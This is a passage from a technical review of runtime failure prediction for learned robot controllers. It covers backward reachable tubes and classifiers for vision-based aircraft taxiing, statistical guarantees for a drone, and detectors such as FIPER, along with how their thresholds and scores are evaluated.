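The tube contains the states whose value is zero or less. Suppose the edge is 10 m from the centreline. If the aircraft drifts out to 9.2 m and comes back, its starting state has a value of 0.8, so it is safe. If the aircraft drifts to 10.5 m, the value is −0.5, so the starting state is in the tube.

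Calculating the value doesn't require a full run from every state. In simplified form,

V(x, t) = min( l(x), V(x′, t + Δt) )

where x′ is the state that the aircraft reaches a moment later. The calculation begins at the time limit, where the value is just l(x), and works backwards. It needs the steering command for each state only once, so one image per state is enough. Gupta and colleagues used a grid of 101 × 101 × 101 states, about a million, and had a flight simulator draw what the camera would see in each.

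Chakraborty and Bansal also calculated the tube for an imaginary aircraft with perfect position estimates. This tube lay entirely inside the one for the real network. The vision network causes the failures that start from states between the two, and these states were concentrated near the edges of the runway. An aircraft there that points away from the centreline has little of the runway in view, so the network estimates its position badly.

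Chakraborty and colleagues compared tubes for different times of day and levels of cloud cover. Clouds made little difference, because the network's input is a blurred, averaged version of the image. The aircraft's own shadow, which falls across the runway in the evening, also had little effect. Darkness prevented some failures and caused others. From one starting state, the aircraft left the runway in the morning because the network mistook a marking at the side for the centreline. At night the marking was too dim to cause this error. From another state, the aircraft left the runway only at night, because the network couldn't detect the centreline.

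### Training a classifier on the tube

While taxiing, the aircraft has only a camera image, not its true position, so it can't check whether it is in the tube. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to recognize images taken from inside the tube.

They calculated tubes for 12 conditions, covering three runways at 9 am and 9 pm under clear and overcast skies. In each condition they picked 20,000 random states, generated an image from each and labelled every image from inside the tube as anomalous. This gave them 240,000 automatically labelled images. Training a standard image network on them took about an hour.

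They tested the classifier at 5 pm, a time absent from its training data, on the three familiar runways and at two new airports. Its recall, the share of anomalous images it flagged, ranged from 90.3% to 97.4%, and its accuracy on all images ranged from 89.7% to 98.2%. Both were lowest at one of the new airports, KSFO, while recall at the other was about as high as on the familiar runways.

These figures are per image, so a recall of 90% doesn't mean that the classifier misses one runway departure in ten. The aircraft processes about 25 images a second with the classifier running, and a later image may set off the alarm, though with less room left to react. All the tests, including those at new airports, used the same flight simulator, so they don't show how well the classifier would work with a real camera.

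The classifier flagged images taken close to the edge lines and images with markings that the vision network confuses with the centreline. It also flagged one view by day but not by night, when the runway lights help the network locate the aircraft. It learned these patterns without having them specified in advance.

### Cheaper labels that failed

Calculating a tube takes a lot of work, and Gupta and colleagues checked whether simpler labels would do. One option is to label images by the size of the network's error, but in the two runs already described, the aircraft with the large error stayed on the runway and the one with the small error left it. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that the steering rule handles the large error during the run. A classifier trained on these labels would stop the first aircraft needlessly and fail to flag the second.

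Errors of the same size can have different effects depending on their direction. If an aircraft 8 m from the centreline estimates that it is 10 m away, it steers back harder than it needs to. If it estimates 6 m, it steers back more gently and may run off the edge.

Gupta and colleagues also trained five versions of the vision network from different random starting weights, and labelled an image as anomalous if the five estimates disagreed too much. In one region of states, all five confidently gave wrong estimates, so the label missed the failures there. Near the middle of the range of states, they disagreed even though the aircraft was safe. Networks trained on the same images probably share many mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

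The 2024 work added a method called SCOD, which measures how much a new image's effect on the network differs from that of the training images. SCOD matched the tube better than the other two methods, but still missed much of its shape.

### Slowing down after an alarm

In the taxiing experiments, the fallback reduces the aircraft's speed by 0.01 m/s for each image the classifier flags and returns to normal control at the first image it doesn't flag. With this fallback, the tube for one test condition shrank from 25.75% of the states considered to 18.24%, which removes about 29% of the failures. The percentages refer to a grid that includes many positions an aircraft would rarely be in, such as close to the edge and pointing outward, so they aren't the probability of leaving the runway on an ordinary taxi.

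Slowing down helps the aircraft recover because the steering command sets its turn rate, so a slower aircraft turns in a tighter circle. But part of the improvement may only be delay. Gupta and colleagues used a time limit of eight seconds for their tubes, so an aircraft that leaves the runway after nine seconds instead of seven would count as saved. At 25 flagged images a second, the aircraft would need 20 seconds to stop from 5 m/s, and after eight seconds it would still be moving at 3 m/s.

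With the 2024 version of the classifier, the same fallback reduced the tube to 14.83%. Chakraborty and colleagues tried switching to a noisy GPS position after an alarm, which also shrank the tube considerably. Other systems might hand control to a person.

Training on the simulated failures can also improve the policy. When Chakraborty and colleagues added failure images from one runway to the vision network's training data, its tube shrank by 20%. At another airport, the retrained network did worse than the original in some states. It failed where a second runway joined from the right, a scene the added images didn't contain.

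### A guarantee for familiar runways

Gupta and colleagues gave no guarantee for their classifier. The 2024 work adds one with conformal prediction, a method that sets a threshold from examples the classifier hasn't trained on. Chakraborty and colleagues took anomalous images from the training conditions and chose a threshold that the classifier's scores exceeded for at least 99.5% of them. For a new anomalous image from the same conditions, this gives

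P(alarm | image is anomalous) ≥ 0.995

The drawback was a very sensitive alarm, which went off whenever the classifier put the probability of failure at 1.9% or more. The table compares this threshold with the usual 50% on clear evenings. The training conditions included mornings and nights but no evenings.

| Airport | Runway in training data | Recall, usual threshold | Recall, new threshold | Accuracy, usual threshold | Accuracy, new threshold |
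|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMWH | Yes | 98.8% | 99.5% | 95.3% | 90.5% |
| KATL | Yes | 99.4% | 99.9% | 97.5% | 94.3% |
| PAEI | Yes | 98.1% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 98.8% |
| KEWR | No | 95.3% | 98.1% | 94.9% | 89.0% |
| KSFO | No | 99.4% | 99.9% | 84.8% | 72.3% |

Recall fell short of 99.5% at two airports. Chakraborty and colleagues had expected this, because the guarantee covers only images from the same conditions as the calibration examples. The larger problem was at KSFO, where the classifier caught almost every anomalous image but raised a needless alarm on more than a quarter of all images. The 2023 classifier also did worst at this airport, where it wrongly flagged about one safe image in ten.

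Recalibrating with labelled images from the test conditions raised the average recall to 99.5%. Those labels come from a simulator, so an engineer would need to simulate each new airport before an aircraft taxied there.

### A bound on wrong predictions

*Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* provides a different guarantee for the drone that flies among cylinders. Its predictor is a neural network that runs 20 times a second on the four latest depth images. The drone needs about half a second to stop, so an alarm is useful only if it comes at least ten images before the crash.

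The researchers trained the predictor on 20,000 simulated courses. They counted a flight as an error if the predictor raised an alarm on a safe flight or stayed silent before a crash. The images within a flight depend on one another, but each flight produces a single right or wrong result, and these results are independent. That allowed the researchers to use PAC-Bayes theory, as the cost-based detector does, with a distribution over predictors where that detector has one over policies. With probability at least 1 − δ,

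expected error ≤ average training error + √( [KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N / δ)] / 2N )

where N is the number of training courses and KL(P‖P₀) measures how far training moved the distribution of predictors from its starting point.

| Courses | Flights that crash without the predictor | Bound on wrong predictions | Wrong predictions in simulation | Wrong predictions on the real drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
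| Standard | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 |
| Obstacles hidden behind others | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 |

On the real drone, the predictor correctly predicted all 11 crashes and made three errors, all false alarms. After an alarm, the researchers flew the course again without the predictor to find out whether the drone would have crashed. Eleven crashes are too few to rule out a miss rate as high as about 24%.

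A predictor can have a low bound on its total error rate and still be useless. Suppose a flight fails if the sum of two numbers exceeds 1, each number is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, and the predictor is given only one of them. One flight in eight fails, but the predictor with the fewest errors never predicts failure. The paper therefore also derives a bound with adjustable weights for misses and false alarms, which works even if failures are fairly uncommon. For a policy that succeeds 99.9% of the time, this bound might need a very large number of simulated flights.

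All these bounds assume that new courses come from the same random procedure as the training courses, but not that the policy is familiar with them. The hidden obstacles were placed to make the policy fail, and the predictor could still anticipate its crashes because it was trained on thousands of them. To make the real tests resemble the simulated ones, the researchers also replayed recorded flights of the real drone in simulation, and on the real courses they calculated the depth images from the tracked positions of the drone and the cylinders.

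### Yellow lines

One test runway in the taxiing experiments had yellow lines, which caused vision network errors that led to failures. None of the training runways had yellow lines, and the classifier predicted these failures poorly. The 2024 classifier had the same weakness, despite its more sensitive threshold.

The main objection to learned failure predictors is that the predictor is itself a learned model, so it can encounter unfamiliar conditions just as the policy can. In those conditions, the absence of a warning is weak evidence that the robot will succeed. If the same unfamiliar feature causes errors in both the predictor and the policy, the robot fails without warning.

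Recent work on robot arms suggests that this weakness is common. Mahato and Ren trained a simple predictor on values inside OpenVLA, using failures that occurred with a black rectangle over the camera image. When tested on the same disturbance, the predictor scored 0.972 at ranking moments shortly before a failure above other moments, where 0.5 is chance. When they shifted the camera image instead, the score fell to 0.689. The 0.972 is probably too high, because the training and test rollouts shared tasks and starting positions.

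*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati et al., 2026) tested a similar predictor on a real arm in scenes with clutter, new objects and changed lighting. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are justified. When the arm ran π0, a predictor trained and calibrated in ordinary conditions scored 0.41, while a rule that raises an alarm on every rollout scored 0.73. F1 favours that rule when most rollouts fail, but the predictor's result is still poor.

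Rajaprakash and colleagues then added rollouts with deliberate changes, such as distracting objects and reworded instructions, to the predictor's training and calibration data. The score rose to 0.54, still below the rule that always raises an alarm. With another policy, π0-FAST, it rose from 0.75 to 0.81, above that rule's 0.77. They also found that a predictor trained in simulation and calibrated on real rollouts did better than one that used only real rollouts. Adding variety helps, but somebody has to think of each change first, and they might not think of yellow lines until those have caused a failure.

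Another approach reduces what the predictor must recognize. Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles*, edited recorded traffic scenes to hide one vehicle from the self-driving car's planner. They then scored the resulting plan in the full scene as safe, risky or safety-critical. A network trained on these examples classified about 90% of new cases correctly. However, it needs a separate monitor to detect that the car has missed something, and roughly where. If both the car's perception and this monitor miss an unfamiliar vehicle, the network cannot predict the failure.

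### Whether novelty detection is still needed

Zhang and colleagues label each rollout only by whether it succeeded, so that the robot doesn't call for human help just because a scene looks unfamiliar. But a predictor trained on these labels can still be wrong in scenes unlike those it learned from.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, put novelty detection inside the failure predictor. Their robot has a world model, a network that predicts the result of each possible action. A safety filter uses these predictions to calculate something like a backward reachable tube, and overrides the policy when the robot is heading for failure. The world model can be badly wrong about situations missing from its training data. In one example, a simulated car drove into a danger zone that was not in the training data, and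 the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place.

To prevent this, Seo and colleagues trained several networks to predict the next step and measured how much their predictions disagreed. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the filter treats the predicted step as a failure. They tested this from 1,000 starting positions on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the stack.

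| Safety filter | Failed | Succeeded | Ran out of time | Share of time the filter overrode the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7.2% |
| Novelty only, trained on successes | 28% | 71% | 1% | 13.5% |
| Known failures and novelty | 20% | 72% | 8% | 37.7% |

The combined filter failed least often, which is good evidence that neither signal makes the other redundant. But it intervened about five times as often as the filter that used only known failures, and most of the failures it avoided became unfinished attempts rather than successes.

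Disagreement between the networks works better here than it did on the runway because Seo and colleagues' networks disagree about what an action will lead to, which is what the filter has to predict. The five taxiing networks disagreed about where the aircraft was. In a test with the simulated car, where the training data contained no failures, disagreement about the results of actions identified 95% of the unsafe states, compared with 56% for a method based on how common each state was in training.

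This doesn't solve the problem of the yellow lines, because Seo and colleagues assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and meets no unknown visual distractions. They also warn that the world model can be wrong in familiar situations.

Their results suggest that a robot with a failure predictor can rely less on novelty detection. A traditional novelty detector compares current conditions with the policy's training data, but this robot needs to compare them with the predictor's training data. That data can be much broader because training the predictor requires only a record of which simulated flights crashed, whereas training the drone's policy requires examples of good flying. Engineers can therefore include hundreds of wall colours that the policy never trained on. If the drone flies safely past all of them, the predictor can learn not to raise an alarm, and a novelty detector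 based on the same data wouldn't raise one either. A colour outside that range would still trigger an alarm, usually a needless one.

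## Predicting failure from successful runs alone

The failure predictors for the taxiing aircraft and the small drone learned from thousands of simulated failures. Engineers can rarely do the same for a robot arm with a learned policy, because it is hard to simulate how a rope bends or a cup slips. They usually have only successful runs, from the demonstrations that trained the policy and the test rollouts that went well.

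A monitor built from successful rollouts alone can measure only how much the current rollout differs from them. This difference predicts failure if successful rollouts look much alike and failing ones look different.

*InFeR* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) relies on this assumption openly, treating any input outside the distribution of the successful training data as a failure. Its policies steer a walking robot by camera. The method retrains the policy with a penalty that removes details irrelevant to steering from its internal representation, then scores each image by how far its representation is from the normal range. Real-world trials tested several problems absent from the training data, including a blacked-out camera, a blocked path and a person stepping in close. The detector went off in 90% to 100% of the trials of each kind. The robot then backed away or turned, and called for help if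 that didn't work.

All of these trials contained a failure, and the researchers had picked failures that were also novel, so the trials can't measure how often the robot would stop for something unfamiliar but harmless. In one of their recorded examples, chairs and tables set off the alarm too early.

The assumption is more reasonable if the detector compares the robot with successful rollouts and not just with familiar scenes. A gripper closed on air or a mug lying on its side is rare in successful rollouts even when the scene is familiar, so a detector fitted to those rollouts may flag it. But successful rollouts also vary, and an arm that grasps the mug on the second attempt will look unusual for a while too.

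### Two warning signs at once

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* presents FIPER, a detector that raises an alarm only if the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's choice of action is also uncertain. Römer, Kobras and colleagues built it for policies that draw their actions partly at random. At each decision, such a policy outputs an action chunk, a plan for the next 8 or 16 actions, and the robot carries out the first 4 or 8 before the policy outputs another.

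FIPER measures unfamiliarity with random network distillation. This method uses two neural networks, which both take the policy's embedding e of the current observation. The target network g has random weights that never change. Engineers train the predictor network f to reproduce g's outputs on embeddings from successful rollouts. The score is the difference that remains:

novelty score = ‖f(e) − g(e)‖

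The outputs of g are arbitrary, so f learns to match them only where it has had examples, and the two tend to differ more on unfamiliar inputs. The method worked much worse when Römer, Kobras and colleagues tried it on raw images instead of the output of the policy's encoder. They argue that the encoder has learned to leave out visual details that are irrelevant to the task.

To measure how unsure the policy is, FIPER draws between 30 and 256 chunks from it for the same observation. It divides the space of possible gripper positions into cells, counts the share p_c of the samples that fall in each cell c, and calculates the entropy for each future step:

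entropy = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c

The uncertainty score is the sum over all the steps in the chunk.

Entropy suits these policies better than variance because a task can often be done well in more than one way. Suppose an arm can pass an obstacle on the left or the right. If half of the sampled positions fall in one cell on the left and half in one cell on the right, the entropy is 1 bit. If they spread evenly over eight cells from left to right, some of them inside the obstacle, the entropy is 3 bits. The even spread has less than half the variance of the left-right split, so variance would wrongly rank it as less uncertain.

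A policy can often recover from one strange image, so FIPER adds up each score over a sliding window of recent decisions. When Römer, Kobras and colleagues used only the latest score, most successful rollouts set off false alarms. Adding up all scores since the start of the rollout could improve accuracy, but the alarms came much later. Failed rollouts usually last longer, so their totals end up higher, and a detector that relies on this mostly detects that the robot is taking too long.

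### Setting thresholds from successes

FIPER sets its thresholds with conformal prediction, and *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) has a compact example. For each task, the researchers recorded 19 successful rollouts and used the highest score from any of them as the threshold. If another successful rollout takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 rollouts. The chance that it ranks first and raises a false alarm is therefore at most 1 in 20, or 5%, however many decisions the rollout contains.

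In general, with M successful rollouts and a limit δ on false alarms, the threshold is the k-th smallest of the M highest scores, where

k = ⌈(M + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. If k is greater than M, there aren't enough rollouts for that limit. With ten rollouts, the lowest possible limit is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

A single constant threshold can be too loose early in a rollout, when scores are usually low. FIPER can instead use a band, which follows the average score throughout successful rollouts and adds a margin based on the largest deviations from that average. The limit on false alarms still holds for the band. It also holds for the combined detector, because two warning signs can't occur together more often than either one occurs.

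FIPER's third option is a step-by-step threshold, set at each point in the rollout using only the calibration scores from that point. It is more sensitive, but it doesn't limit the false alarm rate over the whole rollout, because each decision is another chance to exceed the threshold. If a successful rollout had a 5% chance of exceeding it at each of 20 independent decisions, it would set off an alarm 64% of the time. Real scores are correlated between decisions, so the true figure would be lower.

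### Results on five tasks

Römer, Kobras and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones. A simulated arm sorted blocks by pushing them into boxes of the same colour, another placed blocks on a target area, and a simulated pusher moved a T-shaped object into position. A real arm folded a rope into a pretzel, and a real mobile robot pushed a chair under a table. For many of the test rollouts, the researchers changed the size of the objects or where things started. These changes made failure more common, but many rollouts in the unfamiliar conditions still succeeded. The sorting arm, for example, succeeded 89% of the time in familiar conditions and 57% of the time in changed ones.

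The table shows the share of failed rollouts that FIPER caught and the share of successful rollouts that it cleared, meaning it raised no alarm during them. For comparison, the table shows the share cleared by FIPER's uncertainty score alone and by a clustering method, which groups the embeddings from successful rollouts and scores an observation by its distance from the nearest group.

| Task | Test rollouts | Failures caught by FIPER | Successes cleared by FIPER | Cleared by uncertainty score alone | Cleared by clustering |
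|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 400 | 75% | 57% | 54% | 20% |
| Placing blocks | 800 | 84% | 62% | 61% | 51% |
| Pushing the T | 300 | 98% | 44% | 43% | 17% |
| Folding a pretzel | 20 | 100% | 70% | 64% | 30% |
| Pushing a chair | 20 | 100% | 93% | 60% | 0% |
| Average | | 91% | 65% | 56% | 24% |

The clustering method caught 99% of the failures, but only by raising an alarm on most rollouts. In the chair task, it raised an alarm right at the start of every rollout. All of the test rollouts in this task counted as OOD, so the method was correct about novelty, but the robot still succeeded in about two thirds of them.

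FIPER is clearly better than this, although it still raises a false alarm on about a third of successful rollouts. The table also shows that the novelty score contributed little in simulation, where adding it to the uncertainty score lowered the false alarm rate by at most three percentage points on each task. Most of the average gain from adding it comes from the chair task, which had only 20 test rollouts.

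For each method, Römer, Kobras and colleagues also chose the windows and threshold type that did best on average across these same five tasks, so results on new tasks would probably be somewhat worse. FIPER's best windows covered 25 and 50 decisions, but the longest chair attempt had only 22. In that task, the scores therefore added up from the start of each attempt, which the windows were meant to avoid.

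The next table shows FIPER's results if it raises an alarm when either score is too high. The last column gives the average time of a correct alarm as a share of the maximum rollout length.

| Alarm requires | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes cleared | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs | Constant | 59% | 87% | 0.45 |
| Both signs | Band | 72% | 84% | 0.47 |
| Both signs | Step by step | 91% | 65% | 0.30 |
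| Either sign | Constant | 93% | 43% | 0.20 |
| Either sign | Band | 98% | 18% | 0.08 |
| Either sign | Step by step | 100% | 5% | 0.02 |

With the step-by-step threshold, raising an alarm on either sign catches every failure, but only 5% of successful runs avoid a false alarm. Such a monitor would stop nearly every rollout at the start. Römer, Kobras and colleagues suggest the more sensitive rule may still make sense where a failure could injure someone, but they recommend combining it with the constant threshold.

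### What the limit on false alarms covers

FIPER gets its best results with the step-by-step threshold, which has no overall limit on false alarms. The other two thresholds have a limit, but it covers only successful rollouts under the conditions used for calibration. It no longer applies if, for example, the lighting changes and the robot still succeeds, which is a case where a failure predictor is supposed to do better than a novelty detector.

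Römer, Kobras and colleagues tested FIPER with false-alarm limits from 1% to 10% and averaged the results. Even when FIPER required both signs, it raised false alarms on 13% of successful rollouts with the constant threshold and 16% with the band, both above the highest limit. The researchers attribute the excess to the changed conditions in the tests.

Two other problems arise even in familiar conditions. The real tasks had only ten calibration rollouts each, and the formula for the constant threshold needs more for any false-alarm limit below about 9%. Römer, Kobras and colleagues also trained the novelty networks on the rollouts they used to set the thresholds, although the proof requires separate ones. Networks match their training examples unusually well, so the resulting thresholds are probably too low. The researchers found that reusing the rollouts worked well in practice, but they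 suspect that separating them and adding more would bring the false-alarm rate closer to the limit.

More data from the same conditions wouldn't extend the limit to benign shifts. Adding successful rollouts with larger blocks or dimmer lights to the calibration set would make the limit cover that mixture of conditions, but the thresholds would probably rise, so the detector would miss more failures.

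There is no limit on misses in any of these cases, because that would require recorded failures.

### Other ways to use successful runs

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) introduced Sentinel, which detects failures with two monitors instead of measuring the novelty of observations. Agia (2026) explains in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* that unfamiliar observations may be harmless and that failures often develop from a series of related errors. One monitor compares successive action chunks where they overlap in time to catch erratic behavior, in which the policy keeps changing its plan. The other uses a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, to judge from video whether the robot is making progress. This second monitor can catch an arm that does nothing, and its slowness is acceptable because a stalled robot rarely needs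 an instant response. Together, the monitors detected over 97% of failures in simulated and real tasks.

In FIPER's tests, Sentinel's consistency monitor on its own detected only 52% of failures and raised no alarm on 83% of successful runs. Römer, Kobras and colleagues explain that a policy's plan also changes abruptly when it settles on one of several good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left. They didn't test Sentinel's vision-language model because it can't warn of a failure before the errors become visible.

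*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) uses a vision-language model to separate harmless anomalies from failures. Its system, FIDeL, compares each part of the camera image with demonstrations of the task. If enough parts look abnormal, the vision-language model receives the image, a matching image from a demonstration, a heatmap of the abnormal areas and a description of the task, and classifies the anomaly as harmless or as a threat to the task. In a soldering task, stray screws on the work surface are harmless, but a dropped soldering iron is a failure. The filter sometimes classifies real failures as harmless, and FIDeL can miss errors that depend on order, such as pressing the right buttons in the wrong sequence.

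Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, measure whether two copies of a policy disagree about what to do. Policies of this kind start from random numbers and turn them into actions in small steps, and a velocity field gives the direction of each step. The researchers fine-tune the same policy twice on the same data in a different order. Their velocity-field disagreement (VFD) is an average over the steps of

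s / (1 − s) · ‖v₁ − v₂‖²

where v₁ and v₂ are the two directions and s runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, so disagreement near the final action counts most. In tests that included added background objects such as fruit, VFD cleared 81% of successes, compared with 58% and 54% for two methods that measure the novelty of observations. One of those was FIPER's random network distillation.

VFD's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures it caught and the share of successes it did not flag, was 72%, which implies that it caught about 63% of the failures. The better of the two novelty methods had a balanced accuracy of 64%, which implies that it caught about 70%. VFD therefore scored higher because it raised fewer false alarms. Its two copies come from the same pretrained policy, so they may share mistakes, as the five taxiing networks did when they confidently agreed on wrong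 estimates.

*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network on rollouts labelled as successes or failures, unlike detectors that learn from successes alone. The network's inputs are how much successive action chunks disagree where they overlap and how large the commanded actions are. The researchers scored detectors by how well they ranked failures above successes after the first quarter of a rollout, where 50 is chance. With one policy, ActProbe scored 69.7 on tasks from its training data and 72.1 on new ones. The researchers' own version of FIPER, which needs no failures, scored 67.0 and 71.0. Training on labelled failures therefore improved detection only slightly in this comparison.

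ActProbe faced a hard test: it was trained on a different robot in simulation, then tested on a real humanoid robot without retraining. It was right in 11 of 24 trials, no better than a coin toss. The two other detectors were right in five trials and one trial.

### How much of novelty detection remains

Judging the same alarms by task failure changes a detector's score. Rolland and colleagues first tested FIDeL's anomaly detector by counting an alarm on any abnormal image as correct. When they instead counted harmless anomalies as normal, the share of normal images that the same detector cleared fell by 23% on the soldering task. With the vision-language filter added, FIDeL caught 85.8% of the images showing failures and cleared 74.8% of the rest.

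The detectors have changed less than the tests. InFeR measures novelty alone, FIDeL starts with it, and FIPER requires it for an alarm. VFD also responds to unfamiliar situations, because copies of a policy tend to disagree where their training data gives little guidance. But an unfamiliar pan in the background raises the VFD score only if it affects the actions the copies choose. The score is therefore more closely tied to the task, although the copies may choose different actions that would both succeed.

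Calibration has hardly changed. FIPER, VFD and ActProbe all set their thresholds on ordinary successful runs, even though ActProbe also has labelled failures. A harmless change that raises the scores can therefore still cause false alarms in all three.

A robot in regular use will eventually fail, and a few failures may be enough to train a useful monitor. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes monitors trained on at most 11 failures of one task on a physical robot and at most 14 of another. In simulation, a similar monitor separated failed rollouts from successful ones with scores of 0.93 and 0.97 on two groups of tasks, where 0.5 is guessing. But most of its alarms came after the failure had begun.

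## How to score a detector

A detector can score well and still be of little use, as with the monitors trained on a handful of failures, which raised their alarms late. A detector's score depends on which rollouts the test contains, how the researchers label them and what they count as catching a failure.

### What the test has to contain

In a novelty benchmark, images from the training collection are labeled normal and images from another collection are labeled OOD. Researchers can get labels for a failure predictor only by running the policy and recording the outcome.

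*LIBERO-Pro2.0* shows why the test conditions alone can't determine whether an alarm is correct. When the robot arm started in an altered configuration, π0's success rate fell from 63.8% to 19.2%, while that of another policy, LingBot-VA, went from 98.5% to 98.3%. An alarm on these rollouts would usually be right for π0 and almost always wrong for LingBot-VA.

The timing of a change matters too. LingBot-VA succeeded in 6.3% of rollouts when the camera changed before the start, but in 60.8% when it changed midway. Two changes together can also reduce success more than either does alone. π0.5 had success rates of 70.0% and 92.5% under two separate changes, but 12.5% when they were combined.

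The test also needs all four combinations of familiar or unfamiliar conditions and success or failure. If every success is familiar and every failure is unfamiliar, a pure novelty detector gets a perfect score. The test set in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* is close to this. None of its 80 successful rollouts was deliberately disturbed, while the researchers caused 230 of its 320 failures by, for example, moving the tissue or blurring the camera. The detector caught 98.7% of the induced failures and 87.8% of the 90 natural ones. It raised false alarms on 2.5% of the successes, but this figure doesn't cover benign shifts.

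Someone also has to check that an altered task is still possible, because otherwise every policy fails it. For *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, people reviewed 19,776 rollouts over six rounds to make sure of this.

### Credit for early alarms

Balanced accuracy, a common measure, doesn't account for when the alarm comes. A detector could get a perfect score by waiting until the last step and checking whether the robot has finished the task, but this wouldn't prevent any failures.

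*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* therefore proposes timestep-wise accuracy. The normalised detection time, DT, is the step of the first alarm divided by the maximum number of steps in a rollout. A caught failure earns 1 − DT instead of 1, and a missed failure earns 0:

timestep-wise accuracy = ½ · (average credit per failed rollout + share of successes cleared)

The table compares three useless detectors with two versions of FIPER, the detector from the same paper that raises an alarm only when observations are unfamiliar and actions are also uncertain. FIPER's figures are averages over its five tasks.

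| Detector | Failures caught | Successes cleared | Average DT | Balanced accuracy | Timestep-wise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm at the first step of every rollout | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| No alarms | 0% | 100% | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always right, but only at the last step | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| FIPER with a band as its threshold | 72% | 84% | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
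| FIPER with a step-by-step threshold | 91% | 65% | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.65 |

The two versions of FIPER have the same balanced accuracy, but the second warns earlier and gets more credit for it. Its average of 0.65 is the best in the paper's comparison, though the useless detectors get 0.50.

Timestep-wise accuracy can also overrate detectors that raise alarms too quickly. In the rope-folding task, the clustering method raised its alarms almost immediately and left only 30% of the successful runs unflagged. Its timestep-wise accuracy was still 0.64, close to FIPER's 0.68, although its balanced accuracy was only 0.65, compared with FIPER's 0.85.

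Another weakness is that DT is measured from the start of the rollout, regardless of when the failure happens. Suppose a rollout lasts up to 500 steps. If the arm drops a cup at step 50 and the alarm comes at step 150, the detector scores 0.7 for a useless warning. If the arm would drop the cup at step 480 and the alarm comes at step 450, the detector scores only 0.1, although 30 steps may be plenty of time to stop.

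The surgical study instead marked the start of each failure and counted only alarms from that moment on. The average delay was 0.98 seconds. This is a sensible way to measure failure detection, but it ignores warnings a few seconds before the needle drops, which would raise timestep-wise accuracy. For a robot that has to stop in time, a better measure would be the share of failures where the alarm comes early enough for it to stop, such as at least half a second ahead for the small drone.

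### How many alarms are real

Balanced accuracy gives failures and successes equal weight, however rare failures are. But the proportion of failures matters a lot to an operator, who has to respond to every alarm.

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts and 5% would fail. A detector with FIPER's averages catches 91% of the 50 failures, or about 45. It correctly passes 65% of the 950 successes and raises false alarms on the other 35%, or about 333. The operator gets about 378 alarms, and only about 12% are real.

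| Attempts that would fail | Alarms per 1,000 attempts | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 630 | 72% |
| 20% | 462 | 39% |
| 5% | 378 | 12% |
| 1% | 356 | 3% |

At a failure rate of 5%, a detector that catches 91% of failures would have to raise no alarm on about 95% of successes for half of its alarms to be real.

Researchers usually test detectors on sets with many failures so they can measure the share caught. Alarms therefore look more trustworthy than they would be in normal use, where failures are rarer. In the surgical test, the detector caught 306 failures and raised two false alarms, so 99% of its alarms were real. With the same error rates and a 5% failure rate, about two thirds of its alarms would be real. Four versions of the detector, trained from different random starting points, caught an average of 93.4% of the failures and raised false alarms on 4.7% of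 the successes. At a 5% failure rate, about half of their alarms would be real. A few percentage points of false alarms barely change the balanced accuracy but can double the number of needless stops.

### Thresholds chosen with the test in view

Many papers report only how well a detector ranks failures above successes, which avoids choosing a threshold. A good ranking means a good threshold exists, but the engineer still has to find it before seeing the failures.

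*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* measured how much this matters for image classifiers by testing 24 monitors against nine threats, including new classes, blurred images and deliberate attacks. Thresholds worked best when tuned on familiar images plus examples of the same threat that appeared in the test. An engineer who could collect such examples would probably train the classifier on them instead. Without them, tuning on familiar images alone worked best. Adding examples of the other eight threats didn't help and sometimes made the thresholds worse.

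In the surgical study, an adapted version of FIPER's uncertainty score caught 29.4% of the failures with a threshold set beforehand on successful rollouts. The same score caught 54.1% with the best threshold chosen after the fact, allowing false alarms on up to 5% of the test successes. Part of the gain came from allowing more false alarms, since the first threshold had produced none. The study's own detector improved only from 95.6% to 96.9%, so comparing the two methods with thresholds chosen after the fact would have made the weaker one look much more competitive.

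The same problem affects other settings. FIPER, for example, chose its windows and threshold type on the test tasks. A stricter test would choose them on four of the five tasks, measure performance on the fifth, and repeat this until each task has been held out once. Benchmarks can help by reserving some tasks for evaluation. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* reserves 8 of its 40 tasks and releases altered versions of the other 32 for training.

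### Scores that follow the clock

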